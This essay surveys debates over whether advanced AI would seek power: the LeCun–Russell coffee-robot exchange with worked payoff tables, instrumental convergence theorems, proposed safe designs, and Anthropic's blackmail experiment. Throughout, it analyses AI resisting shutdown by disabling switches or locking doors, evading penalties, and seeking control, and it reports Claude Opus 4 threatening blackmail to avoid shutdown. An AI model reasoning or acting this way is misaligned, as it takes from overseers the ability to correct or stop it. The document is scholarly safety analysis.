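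Pinker's second reason for calling the stories self-refuting is that people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine would not be "so moronic" as to give it control of the universe without testing it. To anyone who imagines a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer, he replies, "Don't build one." This works against a danger that the builders can recognise in advance, but is less help against a machine that looks safe when they switch it on. Some of his confidence is also out of date. In 2018 he knew of no projects to build AGI and thought the idea commercially dubious, but several large companies now pursue it openly.

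### The 2019 debate

In September 2019 LeCun posted his article with Zador on Facebook, and several prominent researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. A commenter named Elliot Olds objected that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist any attempt to shut it down, because a shutdown would stop it making money.

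Russell gave a simpler example, in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that "switches off" the person. The best solution to the robot's problem includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power. Russell called this result "a simple mathematical observation". His example is a toy version of a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards.

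Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, asked LeCun for an answer. LeCun replied that once the coffee arrives, the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself, and you can turn it off. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent not to have a way of adding new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaved. If a machine went wrong anyway, he expected physical attack or a specialised defensive AI to stop it. Later in the thread, he compared the argument to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which he accepted was true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes.

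Zador asked who had decided that switching off the person was the best solution. A robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, and an all-powerful robot could instead protect itself in other ways, for example by putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. Zador's alternative would spare the person but leave people with no way to take back control.

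### The coffee robot with numbers

Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and nothing else is worth anything. There is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off before it delivers the cup. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.99. If it disables the switch first, it is certain to deliver the coffee and gets 1. It therefore disables the switch, although it gains only 0.01.

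LeCun proposes adding a term to the objective. If the designers subtract 0.02 whenever the robot disables the switch, disabling it is worth 0.98 and leaving it alone is worth 0.99, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the robot can also lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch, and the penalty does not cover doors, it can still get 1.

| What the robot does | Without a penalty | With a penalty of 0.02 for disabling the switch |
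|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disables the switch | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Locks the kitchen door | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The middle row supports LeCun and the bottom row supports Russell. A penalty of 0.02 would fail if the chance of a shutdown rose to 5%, because leaving the switch alone would then be worth only 0.95, compared with 0.98 for disabling it. The designers could make the penalty larger, and any penalty above 1 would always work, since the robot can never gain more than the coffee is worth. It would be harder for them to list every method that has the same effect as disabling the switch, and a more intelligent robot will find more of these methods.

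They could try a broader rule that penalizes anything that makes it less likely that somebody will switch the robot off. This would cover the locked door, but it would also give the robot a reason to fetch the coffee slowly, because a shorter errand leaves less time for anyone to interrupt it.

The risk of retaliation, which Zador raised, also affects the robot's calculation. If tampering with the switch carried a 3% risk that people would notice and stop the robot, tampering would be worth 0.97, and the robot would leave the switch alone even without a penalty for tampering. So Russell's claim that the robot "necessarily" presses the button holds only because pressing it in his example carries no penalty or risk. But the risk of retaliation protects people only while they can retaliate.

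Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose the robot believes that people reach for the switch only when the coffee would do harm, perhaps because the kettle is on fire, and that delivering it then would be worth −1. Disabling the switch or locking the door is now worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, while leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.99, because in the bad case somebody stops the robot and it gets 0. This gives the robot a reason to leave every route to the switch open, including routes its designers never thought of. The remedy works only while the robot believes that the person knows something it doesn't. If it becomes sure that the coffee is harmless and that people reach for the switch by mistake, disabling the switch is again worth 1 and leaving it alone 0.99.

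LeCun is right that a robot fetching coffee gains nothing by staying switched on after it has delivered the cup. Olds's stock trader, however, never finishes its task, because there is always more money to make.

### From coffee to social media

The researcher Francesca Rossi agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to give a robot the ability to kill people and the goal of fetching coffee without also setting its priorities. "Why would we build machines that are not aligned to our values?" she asked, though she thought aligning them was still a research challenge. Richard Mallah replied that there were too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that people had strong economic reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough. Russell answered Rossi's question by saying, "That's what we are doing, all the time," and pointed to social media systems that chose content to maximise clicks.

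LeCun replied that Facebook, where he then worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. He argued that people change an objective when it has bad effects, and that this should be easier with machines than with people because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. He expected mistakes, like the early jetliners that lost their wings, but he saw no high risk of building an existential threat by accident and said that such threats "have to be explicitly designed as such."

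Russell thought the story about Facebook proved his point. The company had changed the objective because it was the wrong one. He described its platform as "not super-smart" but "super-powerful", since it reached billions of people for hours every day. Competent engineers had still given it the wrong objective. He then asked whether anyone had explicitly designed climate change as a threat. He argued that people had created corporations to make profits, and that fossil-fuel companies had then outwitted the rest of humanity about global warming.

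The Facebook example is a counterexample to the claim that only stupid engineers give powerful systems bad objectives. But Facebook corrected its mistake, so the example doesn't show that such mistakes can't be corrected. Facebook could do this because a program that ranks posts can't lock out its engineers, which a superintelligence might be able to do. The fossil-fuel example is closer to what Russell needs, since the companies did resist correction, but the people in them had human motives, so it is better evidence about institutions than about machines.

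LeCun's claim about explicit design conflicts with a comment he made shortly before it in the same thread. He observed that society's attempts to keep corporations and governments in line occasionally fail, and called this "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI". Nobody designed corporations or governments to threaten humanity. If they can do so anyway, existential threats do not have to be explicitly designed, and LeCun needs a reason to think that AI is different.

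Near the end, he said the two sides agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it. They disagreed about the risk of inadvertently producing a system that was powerful enough to be an existential threat and had a bad objective that somehow could no longer be changed. This is a much better statement of the dispute than the one in the article. It is also a claim about how likely accidental rule is, so anyone who makes it is no longer arguing that accidental rule is impossible.

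Bengio suspected that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of fixing misalignment, and Russell might not be. Bengio thought people might well learn to handle the problem but could not yet be sure. LeCun suggested that if an AI became clever enough to foil people's attempts to set its objective, they could build an equally powerful AI to set it for them. He compared this to a method in which one network learns by trying to satisfy another that judges its output. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that training against a fixed one does not work. He also worried that more powerful agents would exploit flaws in their objectives more easily and do more damage, leaving less time to react.

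LeCun also argued, reasonably at the time, that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Developers trained each system in advance to optimise an objective, he said, and it then carried out its task "with no regards to the objective", so it could not spontaneously deviate. Companies have since built and sold agents that plan and act for hours, which makes his argument much less reassuring. His remark also bears on the coffee example, in which the robot consults its objective when it decides what to do. In most modern systems, the objective only shapes what the system learns, so adding a penalty during training may not produce a machine that aims to avoid the penalty. This is a problem for LeCun's safeguards, and it also means that Russell's calculation describes such a machine only if training has made it behave like a consistent maximiser.

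### Designs meant to remove the motive

If nobody can list every bad method in advance, developers might look for a kind of machine that has no reason to use one. LeCun's proposal still gives the machine goals but builds safeguards into how it makes decisions. He wants systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" (LeCun, 2024, Harvard lecture slides). Fine-tuning is further training to adjust a finished model's behaviour.

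His "objective-driven" system would contain a world model, which predicts the results of the system's possible actions. In LeCun's 2026 slides, the system estimates the current situation and considers a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. A task objective scores how well the result accomplishes the task, and guardrail objectives score the predicted states for safety. The system searches for the sequence with the best scores overall. To get from an office in New York to Paris, it would set a subgoal of reaching the airport and, to do that, a further subgoal of finding a taxi, with guardrails at each level.

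This avoids one difficulty with current models, because the system would apply the guardrails every time it planned instead of only learning habits from them in training. But such a guardrail is equivalent to the coffee robot's penalty. It would have to cover every harmful route, and the world model would have to predict the harm. The search could also find plans that score well only because of errors in the world model or the guardrail.

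Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, examined the part of the design that determines what the machine ultimately wants. LeCun (2022) called this the intrinsic cost module and suggested including equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argued that each of these gives the machine a reason to escape human control. A machine that wants a full battery and thinks people might not recharge it has a reason to arrange its own supply. Removing these drives would not be enough, since wanting to design a better solar cell could have the same effect.

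LeCun also suggested drives that would make the machine kind, such as pleasure at the joy of people nearby. Byrnes tried to work out how engineers might build such a drive. They could pay people to watch the robot's video and rate from 1 to 10 how happy the humans in it look, then train a network to predict the ratings. A machine that sought high scores might strap people into beds and keep them on heroin, or make films with odd textures that fool the network. He concluded that nobody knows what to write in the module that would give strong reason to expect the machine to be controllable and still able to do difficult intellectual work.

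Byrnes was criticising his own reconstruction of a few sentence fragments, so LeCun may have something better in mind. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, another researcher's reply, suggests changes that might help. But the passages Byrnes quotes contain a problem that doesn't depend on his reconstruction. To stop the machine drifting towards bad behaviour, the module "must be immutable and not subject to learning", and outsiders must not be able to modify it either. In 2019, LeCun's main reassurance was that people could update a bad objective. Other parts of the 2022 design can learn, but if the fixed part is wrong, the immutability meant to prevent drift also prevents people from correcting it.

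LeCun's design is an agent, so commercial pressure does not count against it. His company, AMI Labs, plans to sell "agentic systems" and hopes eventually to become the main provider of intelligent systems, in industries that include finance and defence.

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, proposed using separate AI services instead of a superintelligent agent. People want particular tasks done, such as translating a text or designing a bridge, and each service could do one task with limited time and resources. Together, the services might match anything such an agent could do, including research on better AI. None would have a goal that lasted beyond its task, and controlling a government would do little to help a service design a bridge.

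Bounded services would remove the motive for rule only if they were good enough that nobody needed an agent, and if they stayed bounded when people connected them. A program that sends a planning service's output to an action service, checks the result and repeats starts to look like an agent, whoever made the parts. Customers also have a reason to want agents, because a company that buys separate services must pay someone to decide what to do next, while an agent does the whole job. The growth of coding agents suggests that many buyers prefer agents.

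Bengio's solution is an AI without agency. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would indicate how uncertain their outputs were. Such a system could help with research. It could also check an ordinary AI agent's proposed actions by estimating the probability that each would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

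The Scientist AI would have to give accurate answers without developing any preference about how people used them. It would also have to resist an easy misuse, in which a person repeatedly asks which action would best achieve some goal and carries out the answer. If it were used as a guard, it would face the coffee problem again, because its estimates would have to stay accurate even when an agent was searching for plans that the Scientist AI would approve.

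Companies have little market incentive to build a system that does less than its rivals. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop safe AI. *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that LawZero has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. In 2019 Bengio tried to mediate between LeCun and Russell. He now regards autonomous agents as the central threat.

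Anthropic has taken almost the opposite approach. It trains its Claude models with a constitution, a long document about the character and values it wants them to have, which assumes that Claude will act as an agent and exercise judgement. The constitution gives a high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI, even when Claude's own ethical judgement might favour doing so. That priority is a sensible precaution against machines like the ones in Asimov's story, which took control because they cared about humanity.

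An approach based on character does not need a complete list of forbidden methods, because a model that really valued human oversight would object to locking people away from its off switch as much as to disabling the switch. But training would have to instil the value itself, not just the habit of professing it, and the value would have to hold in situations unlike any in training and in models much more capable than their trainers. Commercial pressure helps up to a point, since customers want agents they can trust, but it mainly rewards good behaviour that customers can see.

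### LeCun's position in October 2026

LeCun has not changed his mind about the danger. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he blamed the year's incidents with runaway agents on badly built containment. He does think superintelligence is possible, and wrote in his slides from April that machines will eventually surpass humans.

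At a meeting in Seoul on October 12, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean news site inews24. He argued that current AI was not clever enough to control humanity, and that progress would be gradual, so no all-powerful machine could suddenly appear. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. His point about current AI does not apply to a superintelligence. Gradual progress matters more because it gives people time to notice mistakes, but this helps only if they act on what they notice.

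The comparison with jets depends on the standards. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports LeCun's view that nobody can be sure a system will behave safely unless it can predict the consequences of its own actions. He thinks large language models cannot do this reliably. According to Park, he says developers can fine-tune such models not to give dangerous answers, but the Chinese financial site Jinrongjie (2026) reports that he considers fine-tuning alone unlikely to constrain them fully. He expects future objective-driven systems to check safety constraints before they act. He concedes that building them will not be simple, but regards it as an engineering problem.

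In 2019 LeCun said that existential threats must be explicitly designed. His case now depends mainly on engineers building the right safeguards, which he expects them to do. But most agents that companies sell today are built on language models, which by his own account lack those safeguards.

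## The argument that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

Russell's coffee robot had no wish to survive, yet it had a reason to stop people from switching it off. Other researchers have argued that almost any agent would have such a reason, and similar reasons to acquire money, knowledge and control. If they are right, nobody needs to give an AI a drive to dominate, because an ordinary goal could have the same effect. The full argument runs as follows:

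1. Power would help an agent achieve almost any final goal.
2. A superintelligence would have final goals, and would plan well enough to see that power helps with them.
3. What it gained from power would outweigh the costs, including harm to anything else it cares about.
4. So it would seek power.
5. Its goals would be so demanding, and its concern for human control so weak, that no modest amount of power would satisfy it.
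6. So it would seek enough power to rule.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) points out that many writers conclude that an AI would seek power simply because power is useful. People don't always seek what would be useful to them, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Premises 2 and 3 link the usefulness of power to seeking it, and premise 5 links seeking power to seeking to rule. Whether an AI that sought to rule would succeed is a separate question that depends on its abilities.

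### Omohundro's chess robot

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a 2008 conference, that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The argument doesn't require an inner urge. People have no drive to fill in their tax returns, as Bostrom later remarked, but most do it to avoid trouble.

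*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a conference talk transcript, describes a robot that only wants to play chess and takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve that goal. The robot has a strong reason to improve its own software, because that would help it in every later game. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because a change that accidentally altered it would spoil every later game. Like the coffee robot, it will try to stop people from switching it off. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and the robot's goal doesn't include avoiding harm to others while getting them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a reason to rob banks.

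An ordinary chess program does none of this, however strong it becomes, because it considers only moves on a board. Omohundro's robot needs a picture of the wider world that includes banks and an off switch, and some way of acting in that world. The agents that companies now sell come much closer to having both than any chess program did in 2008.

He also expected such machines to become more and more rational. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better. A machine that can rewrite itself would look for flaws like this and remove them, until it behaved as though it were maximising a single measure of value. Bostrom thinks this overstates the case. An agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort.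 An AI might therefore remain less single-minded than the chess robot, which weakens premise 2 but doesn't refute it.

LeCun and Zador, who hold the design-choice view, treat a machine with no drive to dominate as the normal case, so anyone who fears such a drive must explain who would install it. Omohundro expects machines to seek power "unless explicitly counteracted", so on his view developers must explain what they have done to prevent it. If he is right, an omission of the kind in claim D could be enough for an AI to come to rule. But his phrase also implies that good design could remove the danger. He recommends giving machines cooperative goals, and adding laws and enforcement like those that keep most human sociopaths from doing harm.

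### Bostrom's two theses

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gave the argument the form most philosophers now discuss. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the premise he shares with Pinker, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. His version of instrumental convergence is that some means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five such means: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and more resources.

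Each of these instrumental goals has exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. One that arrives after its rivals have claimed all the resources may gain nothing by trying to expand. An agent may also change its own final goals, for instance to convince a partner that it will keep a promise. Omohundro similarly allows that a defeated machine might accept new goals to avoid destruction. A weak AI could therefore have good reasons to let people correct it. Bostrom warns against relying on such reasons, because they last only while the AI is weak. He writes that the behaviour of a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating.

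Orthogonality is a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom says it doesn't make it easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) notes that Bostrom answers critics in his book by appealing to an AI whose final goals are stable and overwhelming. Such an AI may well be possible, but we can't infer from that how often ordinary training would produce one.

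In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Orthogonality is plausible if intelligence means skill at finding the means to a given end, which is roughly how Bostrom defines it. But the claim that machines will surpass people and escape their control requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to consider which goals are worth having. The argument is invalid if the word changes meaning between the premises, and Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false if it doesn't.

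They have a point about superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 sense, since such a machine would presumably exceed people at moral philosophy too. But planning and prediction, whatever we call them, may be enough for gaining power. A machine that could plan better than any general and do better research than any laboratory would be dangerous even if it never questioned whether its goals were worth having. A machine that did question its goals wouldn't have to give them up, because it would need a standard to judge them by, and the obvious source is what it already cares about.

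Objective moral facts might supply the standard. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines this as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory. Bostrom answers that even if everyone who fully understood the moral facts would act on them, an agent could be superb at planning and still be unable to understand them. This protects orthogonality as a claim about possible minds, but we can't infer much from it about a machine that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which may well pick up moral concerns along with everything else.

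### One choice, four outcomes

The instrumental convergence thesis is vague about how wide the range of goals is. A small case makes it more precise.

Suppose a machine must press one of two buttons. One shuts it down permanently. The other keeps three outcomes open, and the machine can later choose whichever it likes best. Nobody knows what it wants, so let the value it places on each of the four outcomes, including shutdown, be an independent draw from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to be its favourite, so keeping options open is best three times in four, even though we haven't assumed that the machine fears death. With 99 outcomes behind the second button, keeping options open would be best 99 times in 100.

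In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved far more general results of this kind. They used Markov decision processes, of which Russell's coffee robot is a toy example, and assumed that the agent always finds the best plan for its rewards. They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measured it by taking the best result the agent could get under each of many possible sets of rewards and averaging them. If the values in the button case are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, and the position with three open outcomes has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

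Turner and colleagues' theorems don't require random goals. Any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest value in only six of them. In the other 18, the machine does better by keeping its options open. Turner and colleagues count reshuffled rewards in this way when they write that "most" reward functions favour an action. They prove that if one choice offers a copy of everything the other offers, with only the labels of the states changed, then at least as many reshufflings favour it as favour the other. If it also offers something extra that some agent would want, more reshufflings favour it than favour the other.

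"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules but removing the usual score. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him and the game ends for good, but if he goes elsewhere, he can still reach thousands of different long-run patterns of play. Most ways of rewarding the game's states therefore make it best to stay alive, even though most of them look nothing like the real score. This result assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run.

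An agent doesn't always do best by seeking power, even in these models. Suppose a traveller can take a direct train to a junction that serves two towns, or a slower one to a junction that serves those two and a third town. The slower train gives her more options, but if each town is equally likely to be her favourite, it is the better choice only one time in three, when her favourite is the third town. Turner and colleagues prove a result with this structure, in which the move that gains more power is best for only a third of random goals.

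They also stress that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. Trained systems rarely find the best possible plan, and most real tasks hide part of the situation from the agent. They only conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### What the count leaves out

Thorstad thinks the theorems are much further from the conclusion than these cautions suggest. Power as the theorems define it is close to what Bales calls power-to, and an agent could seek it to save the whales or benefit humanity. A machine can also resist being switched off without trying to disempower anyone. In the wider argument, resistance to shutdown mainly answers the objection that people could unplug a machine that was already trying to take control, but it doesn't explain why the machine would try.

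He also describes a way to turn the counting argument against itself, by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state contains a harmless private activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 outcomes and the outside world has three, a count like the one above gives a 97% chance that the agent will settle in Dreamland. Either most agents would retire there, in which case developers have an easy fix, or a sensible agent would see that the dreams are much alike and treat them all as a single outcome. But then the number of separate outcomes depends on what the agent cares about, and the count was meant to work without that information.

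A defender can reply that customers will want AI that gets things done outside Dreamland. An agent that cares about a company's profits would place no value on dreams, however many there are. I find this a good reply, but it assumes something about the agent's goals, whereas the original argument started from not knowing them.

Thorstad's deepest objection is that the count leaves out how an agent came to have its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he might easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her multiplies the reshufflings that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, a trained AI's goals are not drawn at random, because its developers choose the training and are trying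 to get a system that lets people switch it off.

The three-in-four figure is therefore not a forecast about real machines, but it could still matter when training fails. Suppose training gives 95 systems out of 100 the goals their developers intended, and leaves the other five with goals no better than random. In the button case, about four of the hundred would then avoid shutdown. Real failures would not be random either, since a system that misses its intended goal probably ends up with one close to it. The theorems don't establish whether a near miss would be harmless. Turner and colleagues accept that developers usually try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

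J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) gives different reasons for scepticism. According to Thorstad, Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but denies that this would lead them to disempower people. Subduing humanity also closes off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with, and an agent can tend to preserve its options without tending to make them as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that nobody can show that AI would seek power in a troubling sense without saying more about its goals.

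Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that Gallow mostly considers single decisions, while an AI would gain dangerous power through a series of them. They add that his brief discussion of such series does not contradict instrumental convergence. This is a fair limit on his result, but it doesn't answer his point about people. An agent that wants to trade or work with people loses something by subduing them, whether that takes one decision or many.

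### How strongly power attracts an unknown agent

The philosopher Tarsney examines how much of the thesis survives these criticisms in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He drops most of Turner and colleagues' assumptions about rewards and considers any agent that faces a finite series of choices and chance events. The agent maximises expected utility, meaning it rates each final outcome and picks the plan with the highest average rating, weighted by probability. Its ratings are random in a weak sense. No outcome is more likely than another to get a given rating, no set of ratings is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

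Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. He defines "wider" in four ways and proves a different result for each.

| What the more powerful choice offers | How the random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Everything the other choice offers, and more | It is more likely to choose power |
| Everything the other choice offers, with room to improve on it in every direction | It is almost certain to choose power |
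| A copy of what the other choice offers but with the outcomes relabelled, and more | It is at least as likely to choose power as not |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve on it in every direction | It is more likely to choose power |

Survival fits the top row, with a little idealisation. A living agent can do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died, or it can do something else. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money or computing power might belong in the row below, if it improved the agent's chances of success whatever its goal.

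Gallow had warned that defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice would make the thesis true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results are simple but informative, since they show that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power. He admits that real choices seldom fit the top two rows, because nearly every action rules out some option that another would have left open.

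He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. It can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each, or it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth gets a value of 1 from ruling out the fourth, but only 5/6 from the other option. An agent that wants just one outcome gets 1/3 from ruling out a different one and 1/2 from raising the one it wants. The more useful option depends on how easily the agent is pleased, so predicting its choice requires knowing something about its goals.

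These gaps matter less for an agent with a real prospect of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility could do better than that, whatever it wants. Absolute power is probably unattainable, but being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is worth nearly as much. Tarsney concludes that such power would tempt most of these agents, unless they already had very good prospects without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything of the kind and seeking power is very risky, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting how AI would behave.

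This makes premise 3 depend partly on what the AI can do. The same goals might lead a weak system to cooperate and a much stronger one to seize control. Good behaviour by today's agents is also limited evidence about a superintelligence, because today's agents have no prospect of seizing control.

Tarsney does not claim to have shown that AI is dangerous. He does not defend orthogonality, and he allows that future systems may predictably have values that make them uninterested in power. An AI might also dislike the act of seeking power, as many people do, and so could turn power down even when it would help the AI reach its other goals. Like Bales, Tarsney notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's, but he expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

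### Enough power to rule

Thorstad thinks that even an AI that sought power would need badly misaligned goals before it sought enough to disempower humanity. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not dangerously so. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. An AI might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might give that harm a reasonable weight but value something else so much that enough of it would outweigh the harm. Suppose an AI counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a million points and each new theorem as a gain of one. It will leave people in charge until it expects taking over to produce more than a million extra theorems. A firm prohibition on disempowering people, or a limit on how much theorems can be worth in total, would prevent this.

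He doubts that developers would produce such systems. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible reasons. But his argument has the same weakness as Pinker's, because a system that understands what people want may not act on it.

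How much power an agent wants also depends on what it could achieve without taking control. Consider an agent that rates outcomes from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best it can imagine. If a successful takeover would get it 1 and a failed attempt 0, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than the value it expects from cooperating. A trader that wants as much money as possible, and values every pound equally, might rate honest trading at 0.001, because that earns so little compared with owning everything. It would attempt a takeover with a 1% chance of success. An agent that wants 32 paperclips can expect perhaps 0.999 from ordering some wire, so it would need a chance of success above 99.9%.

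Bostrom uses the 32 paperclips to argue that even modest goals may not be safe. After making them, the agent could use more resources to check its count again and again. Each check would add less than the one before, but a maximiser with nothing better to do would keep going. The argument holds only if further checking uses up nothing the agent cares about. A small penalty for using resources would stop the checking, at least if the penalty had no gaps like the coffee robot's. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* likewise notes that an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible would be an exception to the usual drives. A time limit also helps, as with Bales's adviser on a single share purchase.

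The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that extreme power may not help an agent much more than a moderate amount, even when its goal is ambitious. Trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks, and an AI might do better by working on its goal directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that for an AI far superior to people, the drawbacks would be small and the benefits very large. Even if direct work were more effective, a system that can do many things at once could do both, just as people look after their health in other ways even though drinking water matters more for staying alive than most other habits. Like Bales, they think the scope of a goal matters. Extreme power would help more with many open-ended goals, which have no limits in space or time, than with closed-ended ones, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that pursue open-ended goals.

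The reply is strongest for an AI that has an open-ended goal and an easy way to take control. Customers want agents that can run a business for years, but most of their requests come with a budget, a deadline and laws to obey. An agent would gain less from unlimited power than the trader would if it had really adopted those limits as part of its goal, but not if it treated them as obstacles.

Another objection is that a trained AI may act on habits that different situations trigger, as people often do, rather than maximise anything. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that any generally intelligent system could plan, and that in planning it would notice the advantages of power. Even a system that acted only on habit might have learned habits that gain power, since training keeps the habits that work. But a system could notice the advantages of power without pursuing it above all else, and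 some of its habits might restrain it from seeking power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think misaligned AI would be dangerous even if instrumental convergence were false. If superintelligent aliens were on their way to Earth and nobody could predict what they wanted, people would have good reason to worry. The comparison supports caution, but it doesn't show that the aliens would want to rule. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that systems with closed-ended goals, or without one consistent set of goals, may be less inclined to seek extreme power, and that researchers still have to test this in complex environments.

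## What current AI systems show about unintended goals

Pinker and LeCun expect engineers to give machines sensible goals. The argument from instrumental convergence holds only if the machines' goals are demanding enough. Both positions therefore depend on whether developers choose the goals their systems act on. Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers have run many experiments on the language models that companies now sell as agents.

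Developers do not write a goal into a language model. After training it to predict text, they use reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes whatever scored well more likely. Two systems that produce the same answers get the same score, even if they would behave very differently in other situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The agent learned to run to the right, which worked just as well while the coin was at that end. Another system was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

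Models given the same training can also end up with different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave them all identical training in good conduct, and the resulting models had different values. Developers can clearly influence a model's values, but the behaviour they reward doesn't determine those values by itself.

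### Blackmail in a fictional office

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known experiment on unintended goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the scenario that caused the most alarm. Researchers gave Claude 4 invented emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Models from every major company in the experiment were sometimes willing to do harmful things of this kind, according to passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), though Anthropic then knew of no case outside experiments.

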